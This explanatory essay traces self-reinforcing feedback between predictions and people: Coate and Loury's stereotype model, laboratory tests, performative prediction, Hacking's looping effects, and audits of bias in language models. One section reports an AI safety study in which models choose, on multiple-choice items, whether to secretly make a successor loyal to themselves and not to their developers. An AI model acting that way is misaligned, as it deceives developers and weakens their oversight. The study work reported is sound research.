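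Suppose nine workers in ten are greens, and employers must now hire purples at the greens' rate of 76%. Because there are so few purples, employers lose less by hiring more of them than by turning greens away. They still believe that 20% of purples are qualified. Hiring every purple with a pass or an unclear result brings the rate to only 52%, so they also hire half of those who fail. But a purple who hasn't trained now has a 70% chance of getting the job, which leaves training worth only 0.3, so 30% of purples train. Employers notice the improvement and hire fewer of those who fail, and over the following rounds the share who train rises to 34%, then 37%, and stops at 40%. At that point one failing purple in three still gets the job, which is just enough to keep 60% of purples from training. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The quota would also be met if employers believed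 that 60% of each group was qualified, but any small dip in their belief about purples would send it down to 40%.

The outcome after the law expires depends on details that a legislator would be unlikely to check. In this example, a belief of 40% is above the dividing line of one-third, so employers keep hiring purples with unclear results, and the share who train rises to 60%. The quota has worked, although the gap closes only after it ends. If employers lost twice as much on a bad hire as they gained on a good one, the dividing line would be one-half. The share of purples who train would then fall back to 20%, and the quota would have to be permanent. If the job were worth 0.8 to workers instead of 1, the quota would close the gap by itself, with 48% of each group training.

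Coate and Loury prove that a quota always removes the stereotype if a stricter standard always reduces the number of people hired. As a rough guide, they expect this when the test reveals little, or when the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the best incentives. When the test is very accurate, a quota can make things worse than before, because nearly all greens train and get the job, and employers must hire nearly all purples, trained or not, to match them.

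Coate and Loury prefer to pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting the job. In the example, a bonus of more than two-thirds of the job's value would lead over a third of purples to train even while employers rejected every unclear result. Employers would then start hiring those purples, and the government could gradually withdraw the bonus. A smaller bonus would help only while it lasted. Paying employers to hire purples carries the same risk as a quota, because it also tempts them to lower the standard too far. Coate and Loury make an exception for a group from which employers hire no one, because a bonus for getting hired would then motivate nobody and a quota may be the only way to begin.

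### Laboratory tests

Economists have tried to produce these traps in the laboratory, where they can make sure the groups are identical. For *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (2018), Dianat, Echenique and Yariv recruited 268 people to play as firms, green workers or purple workers. In each round a worker decided whether to pay for training while a firm, which knew only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. Training was profitable only for a worker who was hired, and hiring was profitable only if the worker had trained. For the first ten rounds training cost greens 200 tokens and purples 600, so purples had no reason to train. Then the economists set the cost at 200 for everyone.

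Even with equal costs, 86% of greens and 61% of purples trained over the next ten rounds, and firms hired 87% of greens and 57% of purples. The economists then paid firms a subsidy for each purple worker they hired, and later withdrew it. The table covers the 12 of 15 sessions in which clear discrimination had developed. In the other three, equal costs had closed most of the gap.

| Subsidy per purple worker hired | Purples hired before, during and after | Firms' average belief that a purple had trained, before, during and after |
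|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 52%, 70%, 42% | 49%, 58%, 51% |
| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 53%, 86%, 47% | 51%, 60%, 49% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 66%, 98%, 76% | 66%, 87%, 83% |

While the subsidies lasted, firms hired purples about as often as greens, or slightly more often. The improvement ended with the subsidies, after ten rounds, because firms had hired purples for the money without changing their minds much about them. Without a subsidy, hiring made sense only if a firm thought the worker was at least two-thirds likely to have trained. A subsidy of 200 tokens lowered that threshold to one-half, and a subsidy of 900 tokens removed it.

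The longer subsidy changed beliefs more, and the change lasted. However, those sessions had started with less discrimination, and the final hiring rate for purples was not reliably higher than the rate before the subsidy. The screen also showed every player the average behaviour of each colour since the first round, including the rounds in which purples had faced triple the cost. Many real records also preserve the effects of past unfairness, but a group without such a display might forget them sooner.

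This game could not test whether quotas patronise, because its workers had most reason to train when they were sure of being hired. In Coate and Loury's model, a guaranteed job removes that reason. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested that model in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*. They easily reproduced the good outcome, in which a quota removes the stereotype, but their players did not behave as the theory predicts for the patronising one. Dianat and colleagues note that the workers in that experiment trained more than they should have, and that a computer played the employers. They also describe a similar experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, in which workers trained significantly more after a quota had ended than while it was in force. So quotas can weaken the incentive to train, as Coate and Loury feared, but there is little evidence that they trap a group at a low level.

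### A model retrained on its own effects

An organisation that retrains a model on data its own predictions have influenced is in much the same position as Coate and Loury's employers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation a general mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that will result if someone deploys a model with parameters θ (the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions). Write Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. There are then two ways for a model to be the best available:

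- A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data that it produces itself. No other θ makes Risk(θ, D(θ*)) smaller.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when each model faces the data that it would produce. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 62% of the time when nobody makes a forecast, and each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. A model trained on the early tosses forecasts 62%, and heads then comes up 65% of the time. After retraining, the model forecasts 65%, and the chance of heads rises to 65.75%. The process settles at the stable model, which forecasts 66% and matches the rate of heads that its forecast produces.

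The optimal model forecasts a 74% chance of heads. The coin then lands heads only 68% of the time, so the forecast is six points too high, but its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.221 against 0.224). The forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. "Optimal" here means only that the model minimizes this error, not that its forecast is accurate or that its effect on the coin is good.

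Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best fit, and β how strongly a change in the data shifts the direction in which the model should adjust. When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Otherwise, retraining may cycle. For example, suppose an event happens when the forecast puts its chance below one-half, and only then. A model retrained on the results will alternate between forecasts of 1 and 0 indefinitely.

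The same condition guarantees that there is only one stable model, so two rival self-confirming beliefs, such as the 60% and 20% in the hiring example, can exist only where the condition fails. It fails in that example because workers' behaviour jumps when employers' belief crosses one-third. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) recasts Coate and Loury's model in these terms and finds that low wages help to satisfy the condition, since workers with little to gain respond weakly to what employers do. When wages are high, a single stable model is no longer guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem therefore applies only where feedback is mild, which excludes stereotype traps.

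### Learning and steering

Someone who replaces a current model φ with a new one θ can reduce error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate with a simple identity:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on the existing data, and reducing it is learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by shifting the data, and reducing it is steering. When the coin's forecaster goes from 66% to 74%, the error on the existing tosses rises by 0.0064, but the shift in the coin reduces the error by 0.0096. A video platform can likewise improve its predictions by learning what people like or by making their tastes more predictable, and a falling error rate alone is not enough to tell which it has done.

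Steering can also benefit the people whose behaviour changes. A reactive employer in Coate and Loury's model adjusts the standard to the workers as they are. Somerstep and colleagues compare this with an employer who anticipates how workers will respond to the standard. This requires the employer to have enough influence for workers to notice the standard. In the worked example, such an employer would see that purples could bring in 0.44 each instead of 0.04, and would start hiring those with unclear results. In the simple model, they find that anticipation raises employers' profits and workers' skills, and sometimes makes the groups more equal. But an employer who can steer workers towards training can also steer them towards whatever else is profitable, and in a richer model of the labour market, anticipation lowered workers' overall welfare and could leave the disparities in place.

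### Why the records cannot show a better state

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak and the error measure is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, then found cases in which the stable model is the worst one possible. In one of these, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the data z always equal 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, so a model does better when θ has the same sign as z. Substituting for z gives a loss of −0.25θ², which is lowest at either end of the range and highest at 0. But the model that best fits the current data is θ = z. Someone who starts at 1, where the loss is lowest, and keeps retraining will move to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and on towards 0, the worst value, even though each new model does better than the previous one on the data just collected.

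At a stable point, no rival model tested on the data does better than the deployed one. But deploying that model produced the data, so they don't show what would happen if a different one were deployed. In the hiring example, employers' records show how many purples train when training is worth 0.2 to them. To know whether a better state exists, employers would need to know how many would train if it were worth 0.6. Purples might have the same costs as greens, in which case 60% would train. Or the four-fifths who don't train now might all have costs above 0.6, in which case a more lenient standard would not lead any of them to train. The records would be the same in both cases, so a larger sample or a more powerful statistical method could not distinguish them.

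*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example. A model predicts that a patient is very likely to die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction is then recorded as correct in the hospital's data, whether or not treatment would have saved the patient. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If staff respond with extra care that keeps those patients well, a useful prediction is recorded as an error.

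Experiments can supply the missing information only if they change what people respond to. Hiring a few purples at random despite unclear results would just confirm that two-thirds of them are unqualified. An employer would have to announce a new standard, make workers believe it and wait for a new cohort to train. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) treats the distribution map for this labour market as a long-run result. It emerges as older workers retire and new ones choose their training under the current hiring policy, so a trial of a few months would be too short to measure it.

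Records from before a system settles can be more informative than those from after. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to recover the strength of the feedback from three successive versions of a model, provided that outcomes respond in proportion to predictions. The coin's forecasts went from 62% to 65% to 65.75%. The second change was a quarter of the first, so the strength of the feedback is one quarter. Once the forecast has stopped at 66%, there are no changes to compare. The method also fails if the world is changing for other reasons, as it usually is.

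Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. This assumption leaves out history, laws, managers and public anger, any of which can change how people respond. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object that the field treats feedback as a technical problem with an equilibrium as its solution. They would rather have institutions keep monitoring and adjusting, and leave the choice of goals to the people with a stake in them. A quota is a good example of this approach, since it changes the distribution map itself and has to come from outside the model. The point about records still holds, because an institution that monitors only its own results has the same blind spot.

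### Stereotypes that fade and stereotypes that last

Hardt's theory also describes a case in which a groundless belief fades. In its basic version, each outcome equals a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, plus the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback strength. Suppose the feedback strength is 0.9 and a model starts out predicting a 20-point difference between two groups that don't differ. The predicted difference shrinks by a tenth at each retraining, reaching 7 points after ten rounds. The feedback prolongs the stereotype without making it permanent.

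If the groups instead really differ by 2 points for independent reasons and the feedback strength is 0.8, the gap grows to 10 points (2 divided by 0.2) and stays there. With a feedback strength above 1, it would grow without limit. Hardt proves that developers can prevent this by penalising large predictions during training, a common technique called regularisation. Retraining then settles on a pattern proportional to the stable signal, however strong the model's influence, as long as that influence is the same for everyone.

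A groundless stereotype fades in Hardt's basic model but persists in Coate and Loury's because people respond to expectations differently in the two models. In Hardt's, people respond in proportion to the expectation, so the response curve can cross the diagonal, where behavior matches expectation, only once. In Coate and Loury's, workers respond sharply around a threshold, so there are two stable outcomes, and history determines which one occurs. A real stereotype could be of either kind, and finding out which would require knowing how people would behave under expectations that nobody around them currently holds.

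## How classifying people changes them and the categories

In Coate and Loury's model, employers' beliefs change how many purples train, but not what it means to be purple. The meaning of real classifications is often less stable. A diagnosis may change how patients behave, and if enough patients change, doctors may have to redefine the disorder. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) calls this two-way process the looping effect. He describes the people whom psychiatrists and social scientists study as "moving targets" because studying them changes them.

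A name alone can't change the people it describes. Hacking lists five things that act on one another: the classification, the people it covers, institutions, experts, and what experts and the public take to be known about those people. This "knowledge" includes mistakes, since doctors act on a false theory they believe just as they would on a true one. Many school systems, for example, identify children with developmental problems and assign them to special services. The staff think they are finding out who needs help, but their criteria also define who counts as autistic. If the services then teach some of those children to cope better, the staff's idea of what autistic pupils are like will change, and the criteria may change too.

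Performative prediction leaves out this last step. Perdomo and colleagues describe each person by features from a fixed set X and an outcome from a fixed set Y. Deploying a model can change people's features and outcomes, but not X or Y. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say in their review of the field that the framework covers "one and only one mechanism", the effect of a deployed model on the data. For example, a bank's model can make more customers default, but the framework can't represent customers changing what the bank means by a default.

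### Multiple personality

Hacking's first example of looping was multiple personality. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases of patients who seemed to switch between distinct personalities, and a few psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen.

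Films and books seem to have influenced how many personalities patients with multiple personality disorder had. *Making Up a Mimic* (Fellows, 2023) retells an account from Hacking's 1995 book on the disorder. An early patient known as Eve had three personalities, and after a film about her came out, most new patients also had three. Then a book and a film told the story of Sybil, who had sixteen, and the average jumped to about sixteen. The kinds of personality spread in the same way. When patients with animal personalities appeared on American talk shows, others developed similar symptoms, and *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds* (Cooper, 2004) reports that some "really did start barking".

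Therapists also began drawing out further personalities as part of the treatment. The larger numbers entered the standard set of symptoms, so the next therapist expected more personalities from the start. Psychiatrists also settled on a cause, forgotten sexual abuse in early childhood. Patients who knew the theory then recovered such memories, which seemed to prove it. In 1991 Hacking visited a bar for people with multiple personalities, although in 1983 he had said confidently that they could never have their own bars, as gay people did.

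Most psychiatrists never accepted multiple personality as a diagnosis. When a patient told one doctor in Ontario that she had it, he asked for her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and said the person on it was the only one he was treating. Hacking thinks such a patient would probably have become a very different kind of person under a doctor who believed in the disorder. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition Dissociative Identity Disorder and stopped expecting patients to have several distinct personalities, and patients stopped having them.

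The rise in diagnoses of multiple personality alone would prove little, because psychiatrists might have become better at noticing the condition. Better detection doesn't so easily explain why the typical number of personalities rose after a film, or why distinct personalities faded when doctors no longer looked for them. Still, nobody randomly assigned patients to doctors who believed in the condition and doctors who doubted it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

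Hacking tries to avoid the dispute over whether multiple personality was ever "real" by distinguishing two claims. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis reject this because they think doctors overlooked the earlier cases, while sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. The second claim is that in 1955 multiple personality "was not a way to be a person". Nobody then understood themselves as having several personalities or dealt with their family and employer on that basis, but by 1985 people did. Both camps can accept the second claim, and looping requires only that one. Looping also doesn't imply that patients were pretending. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, points out that the symptoms could be real and cause real suffering even if a different diagnosis would have produced different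 symptoms.

### Loops that confirm, change or defeat a category

The psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of autism in 1943 for what seemed to be a rare childhood disorder. Some of the children diagnosed with it grew up to speak fluently and acquire social skills, which changed experts' idea of what autism was. Adults who had never been diagnosed then recognised themselves in the new description. Hacking is sure that autistic children existed before 1943, so the loop did not create their condition, but it did make "high-functioning autistic person" a way for people to understand themselves.

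Such a loop makes the statistics hard to interpret. An early British survey found about 4.5 autistic children in every 10,000. Hacking's London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* cites American surveys from 2006 that found 57. Between the surveys, doctors had widened the definition and schools had become more alert to the symptoms, so the two figures cannot show whether autism itself had become more common.

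People also resist their labels. The word "homosexual" began as a medical and legal term in the nineteenth century, and for a time doctors decided what it meant to be homosexual. The gay liberation movement then took over the category and, as Fellows describes it, turned a name for a type of deviant into a fairly neutral description of sexual orientation. Khalidi calls a category self-defeating when people respond to it by moving away from it, as when someone whom others class as a child abuser rejects the label and stops behaving in ways that fit it. Outsiders can also change a category. If campaigners persuaded the public to count child prostitution as child abuse, more people would count as abusers even though nobody had changed their behavior.

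Some categories become less useful because people change in response to them. In Hacking's example from American slang, people who might be thought "square" tried to be "hip", the hip people then moved on to something else, and soon neither word was much use.

Feedback can also stabilise a category. Laimann, in *Capricious Kinds*, objects that philosophers have concentrated on loops that destabilise categories, although stabilising feedback also causes problems for researchers. A self-fulfilling stereotype stabilises its category because the more closely people conform to it, the less reason anyone has to revise it.

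It is less clear how far Hacking's account applies to stereotypes about women or ethnic groups. He deliberately says little about sex and race, because those categories are much older than the sciences that study them and will probably outlast them. He observes that enslaved people in America came to experience their owners' stereotypes as true of themselves, and that the Black power movement tried to change both their view of themselves and what the powerful thought they knew. But his detailed evidence comes from recent diagnoses, for which a historian can name the experts, the clinics and often the year. No profession is in charge of the idea that nurses are women, so a feedback loop involving that idea would be harder to trace. It would probably also be harder to stop, because there is no manual to rewrite.

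### Whether looping happens only to people

Hacking used to think that looping set people apart from everything else scientists classify. Doctors class the bacteria that cause tuberculosis as harmful and vaccinate against them, but Hacking wrote in 1986 that "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words" (quoted in Khalidi). Khalidi answers that words alone don't change people either. The term "multiple personality" changed patients only after therapists used it to decide how to treat them.

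Classification changes plants and animals as well. Cooper gives the example of marijuana, which looks different now because its illegality has led people to grow it in attics and wardrobes. Pigs and sheep look different because farmers have bred from the winners of shows. Hacking replied that people, unlike sheep, become aware of how others describe them. Cooper accepts this difference but sees no reason to think it is a deep one. Only bacteria are affected by antibiotics, but that doesn't place them outside the natural order. It also isn't obvious that categories of people change faster than bacteria mutate.

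Khalidi describes dogs as an example of a complete feedback loop. About 15,000 years ago, people began to single out the tamer wolves, and over many generations they bred the most docile animals. The descendants became so different that people needed new categories for them, first "dog" and later "golden retriever". The dogs didn't need to understand the word "tame", and people don't always need to understand their labels either. Hacking himself wrote in 1999 that women refugees who speak no English may take on the characteristics of "women refugees" because others classify them that way.

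Hacking also argued that new descriptions make new actions possible. He based this on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people act intentionally only under some description of what they are doing. Cooper counters with the example of Ug, who lived before language and bangs two flints together to make music. Ug clearly intends to make music and not a fire, although he has no words for either. This refutes the claim that intentional action requires words, but part of Hacking's argument survives, because Ug must still be able to tell music from fire, which is a simple kind of classification.

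Unlike dogs, people can also wrongly believe that they belong to a category, pretend to belong to it, or hide that they do. A patient who convincingly fakes a dozen personalities changes what doctors believe about the disorder just as much as one who isn't faking. So human loops can start and go wrong in more ways, even if they are not the only loops.

By 2007 Hacking had come to deny that "interactive kinds" formed a distinct class, though he still thought that classifications and people interact.

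Tsou (2025) raises a more damaging objection to the theory in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*. Tsou agrees that classifying people nearly always changes them, but thinks those changes alter the categories much less often than Hacking suggested. Someone who learns that they have depression will see themselves differently and may act differently, but psychiatrists have to revise their idea of depression only if a significant number of patients change in the same way. That may never happen when a diagnosis picks out a biological condition. Infants with phenylketonuria, an inherited inability to process a component of protein, benefit from a special diet whatever anyone thinks of the label. Tsou does accept multiple personality and hysteria as true cases of looping.

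Hauswald (2016), in *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds*, distinguishes between a loop's effects on individuals, on the category and on the kind. An individual changes when, for example, a patient develops more personalities in therapy. The category changes when a manual revises its list of symptoms. The kind changes when the features that typically go together among patients shift, and Hauswald reserves the term "interactive kind" for this case. All three changes happened with multiple personality. With depression, individuals may change while the category and the kind stay the same. The campaigners who redefined child abuse would have changed only the category.

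### AI companions and labels from software

The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. By the early 1940s most of these people were women, and electronic machines then took over the work and the name. Fellows uses this history to explain why the first digital assistants had female voices. When Apple launched Siri in 2011, people online immediately compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Making Siri female and deferential set it apart from such stories, and other companies did the same. The designers of Google Assistant followed the old expectation that women do the assisting, and imagined it as a young woman from Colorado, the youngest daughter of a librarian and a physics professor.

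Newer categories such as "AI companion", "AI partner" and "virtual therapist" are still taking shape. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, argues that they develop through feedback among users, communities, institutions and the abilities of language models. Beyer also counts the models as direct participants in these loops, because they classify people and things as well as being classified. The argument is based on how models observably behave in conversation and doesn't require them to be conscious.

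Fellows takes the opposite view and calls such tools mimics, meaning that they seem to respond to the labels people put on them but are really as indifferent to them as a stone. Psychiatrists eventually gave way when gay people rejected their account of homosexuality, but a mimic cannot be persuaded in this way and only reproduces the categories that went into it. Fellows therefore expects that people who treat these tools as therapists or friends will find it harder to resist or reinterpret their own labels, which would slow down human looping and perhaps social progress too. This is a prediction, and Fellows acknowledges that the results of such relationships are still largely unknown.

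Software can classify people without their knowledge. For example, a borrower may never learn that a bank's model has labelled them "high risk". Hacking's example of refugees suggests that the label can still change them, since the bank's staff can treat them accordingly. But people can't easily resist a label they don't know about. Gay liberation depended on people knowing what doctors called them and finding others with the same label. A hidden category could therefore be more self-fulfilling than a public one.

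### AI models as the thing described

People also hold expectations about AI. Novels, news stories and safety research often describe AI systems that lie, seek power or refuse to be switched off, and developers train new models on this text. Some researchers therefore worry that a model trained on many accounts of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users intend) will behave that way when told that it is an AI. This is called "self-fulfilling misalignment".

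Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. For the third, they added artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses badly, and for the fourth, documents in which it chooses well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

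They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned answer.

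| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions they didn't cover. The bad examples raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the rest. A model that answered at random would pick the misaligned answer half the time. The first model was already close to that rate, and the bad examples moved it to about half. Removing text about AI made the model pick the misaligned answer less often, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so this result doesn't isolate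 the effect of the gloomy stories.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included examples of safe conduct. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to plenty of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, although some ways of adding such text did leave a lasting increase in misaligned answers. These figures all come from multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently on a real task.

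Whether this counts as looping depends on whose account one accepts. Hacking once dismissed microbes that mutate in response to medicine because they "are not aware of what we are doing to them", and by that test a language model qualifies only if it is aware of being described. Khalidi's account doesn't require awareness. Language models fit Hacking's picture better than dogs or bacteria do in that the words themselves change them, with no vaccine or breeder in between. Like dogs, though, they change across generations. A news article about a finished model doesn't alter that model, but it can affect a later one that trains on the article.

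Tice and colleagues tested only the first half of a loop, how descriptions of AI affect models' behaviour. In Tsou's terms, they found feedback from a classification but not looping, which would also require people to revise their idea of AI because the models had changed. That could well happen, since researchers and journalists constantly publish accounts of how the latest models behave, and developers can train the next models on them. AI models can also write the descriptions. In this experiment, six language models wrote nearly 15 million documents about how an AI behaves, and a seventh, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the questions.

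## What models say about social groups and what people take from it

Tice and colleagues found that what people write about AI can change how a model answers. Models also learn about nurses, mothers and financial managers from people's writing and photographs, and then produce new descriptions and pictures of them. For a stereotype to affect how a user judges people this way, the model must learn it and repeat it, and the user's judgments must change in response. Most researchers have tested only one of these steps.

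People disagree about how to measure traits such as warmth or intelligence, so it is often hard to tell whether a model distorts the facts or just reports them. Age is easier to check, so *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studies the assumption that working women are younger than working men. US census data have shown no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce since 2009.

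### From the internet to a model's output

Guilbeault and colleagues began with nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For the largest set, they searched Google Images in August 2020 for 3,495 kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to judge the age and gender of the faces. Women looked younger than men in every collection. Because the judges might have underestimated women's ages, the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

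The film industry may really prefer younger women, in which case those photographs show it accurately. For ordinary jobs, the researchers compared Google's pictures with the census. The government publishes workers' ages by sex only for five broad industries, so they sorted 867 jobs into those five. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year, but in Google's pictures the men were older. In management, the pictures showed a wider age gap than the census did in any year. The categories are too broad to show whether pictures of a particular job, such as accountant, misrepresent the people who do it. The age gap also tended to be larger in pictures of well-paid and prestigious jobs, although the correlations were only about 0.1.

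The researchers tested whether language models learn the same association by examining the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so the researchers could measure whether "secretary" is closer to phrases about women or men, and whether it is closer to phrases about youth or age. In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, categories closer to phrases about men also tended to be closer to phrases about age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Most of these are also old (Word2Vec and GloVe came out years before ChatGPT), but they include GPT-4.

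That correlation could reflect the facts rather than a distortion. Chairmen of the board are mostly men and mostly old, so a model could link the two without treating a woman as younger than a man in the same job. The researchers tested for such a distortion more directly in June 2024, when they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 jobs. They gave it only a job and a name, choosing male and female names that were equally common and suggested the same age and ethnicity. In 34,560 résumés, the model made women 1.6 years younger than men applying for the same job. The women had also graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

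The model then scored every résumé out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. The differences were small. Each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over thirty years. That would hardly matter to someone reading a single résumé, but it might if software ranked thousands and passed on only the top few.

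Guilbeault and colleagues say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. Strictly, a model amplifies a bias only if its output shows a stronger association than its training data. They didn't test that, and outsiders hardly could, because OpenAI hasn't published the data. The résumés in their study show that the model adds an age gap the census doesn't support, but the gap in the training text might have been just as wide.

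### Direct questions and indirect tests

Nobody had directly asked GPT-4o mini what it assumed about women, and newer models usually give egalitarian answers to direct questions because developers train them to. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that this training changes what a model says about a group but not the underlying associations, which then appear in answers to questions that don't mention the group. They compare this with people who sincerely reject prejudice but still show it in indirect tests.

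Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several widely used models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. When asked openly about African Americans, the models described them in positive terms. When dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race, the models assigned speakers of African American English lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death.

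Xiu, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, found a similar split over childcare. They asked GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible a mother, a father or a "parent" is for each of 69 infant-care tasks, such as feeding the baby and settling it to sleep. Both models gave mothers the highest scores and fathers the lowest. Their answers to a questionnaire about gender equality did not explain the gap.

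Mothers do more of the childcare, so a model that rates them higher may partly be describing the world. But the scores were higher still on questions about what the caregiver *should* do, and an accurate description of the world can't justify those scores. It also can't justify the choice of the school principals who phoned the mother after reading that the father was easier to reach.

Some expected associations don't appear in models' output. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models*, asked five Chinese models from 2023 and 2024 for 16,200 short biographies. Each prompt gave a surname and one of 12 jobs, and asked for the person's gender, age, education and place of origin. The job was correlated with gender in all five models (0.28 to 0.45), but it wasn't correlated with the person's region of origin in any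 of them. It was more strongly correlated with age and education, though some of this reflects real differences between jobs, since the list included both teaching assistants and professors. Four of the models sometimes left the gender open, writing "man/woman" for the user to fill in, and one of those four sometimes refused to invent a person, citing privacy.

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) tested more recent models for bias based on facial features rather than race or gender. People readily judge character from faces, although these judgements have little or no basis in fact. The researchers showed the models two computer-generated versions of the same face, one with more of the features that people associate with competence, and asked which person was more competent. They also asked which person to hire as a university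 president, whose startup to invest in and whom to trust with a retirement portfolio. A model that ignored the faces would pick the competent-looking one half the time.

| Model | Judged the competent-looking face more competent | Recommended the competent-looking face |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

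Lehr and colleagues estimate from earlier ratings of the same faces that people would judge the competent-looking face more competent about 63% of the time. They conclude that training models not to endorse race and gender stereotypes hasn't taught them to judge people fairly in general. The percentages may make the models' preference look stronger than it is, because anyone who must choose between two faces and consistently prefers one, even very slightly, will choose it every time. The human figure is also lower partly because it combines the judgments of many people who disagree, whereas each model's figure comes from one model answering repeatedly.

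Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that most such biases have persisted, and often worsened, in later models. The face experiments support this only weakly, because only two of the four models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, come from the same developer. (Lehr, who worked on both papers, owns a stake in a company that helps remove bias from machine-learning models.) These audits show that associations with gender, dialect and appearance survived in models released up to 2025, but they don't show how the newer models released since then behave.

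### What people take from pictures

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether online pictures change what people believe about age. They asked 459 Americans to each consider 22 of the 54 jobs. One group searched Google Images for each job, uploaded a picture, recorded whether it showed a man or a woman, and estimated the average age of people who do that job. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same age estimates.

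People who had uploaded a picture of a woman guessed an average age 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded one of a man for the same job. But they had chosen the pictures themselves, and someone who already thinks of a job as young and female may pick a picture to match. The control group, which saw no pictures of the jobs, provides a better measure. Its members guessed 2.2 years lower for jobs they thought of as women's. The gap was 0.8 years wider among people who had searched for pictures, so most of the stereotype was there before the search, and the search added to it.

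The researchers also say that searching for images amplified bias in hiring preferences, but their main evidence for this is indirect. Members of the control group preferred to hire older people for jobs they thought of as men's. Since they hadn't looked at pictures of those jobs, this shows that people's ideas about gender, age and hiring are related, but not that seeing the pictures changes whom people would hire.

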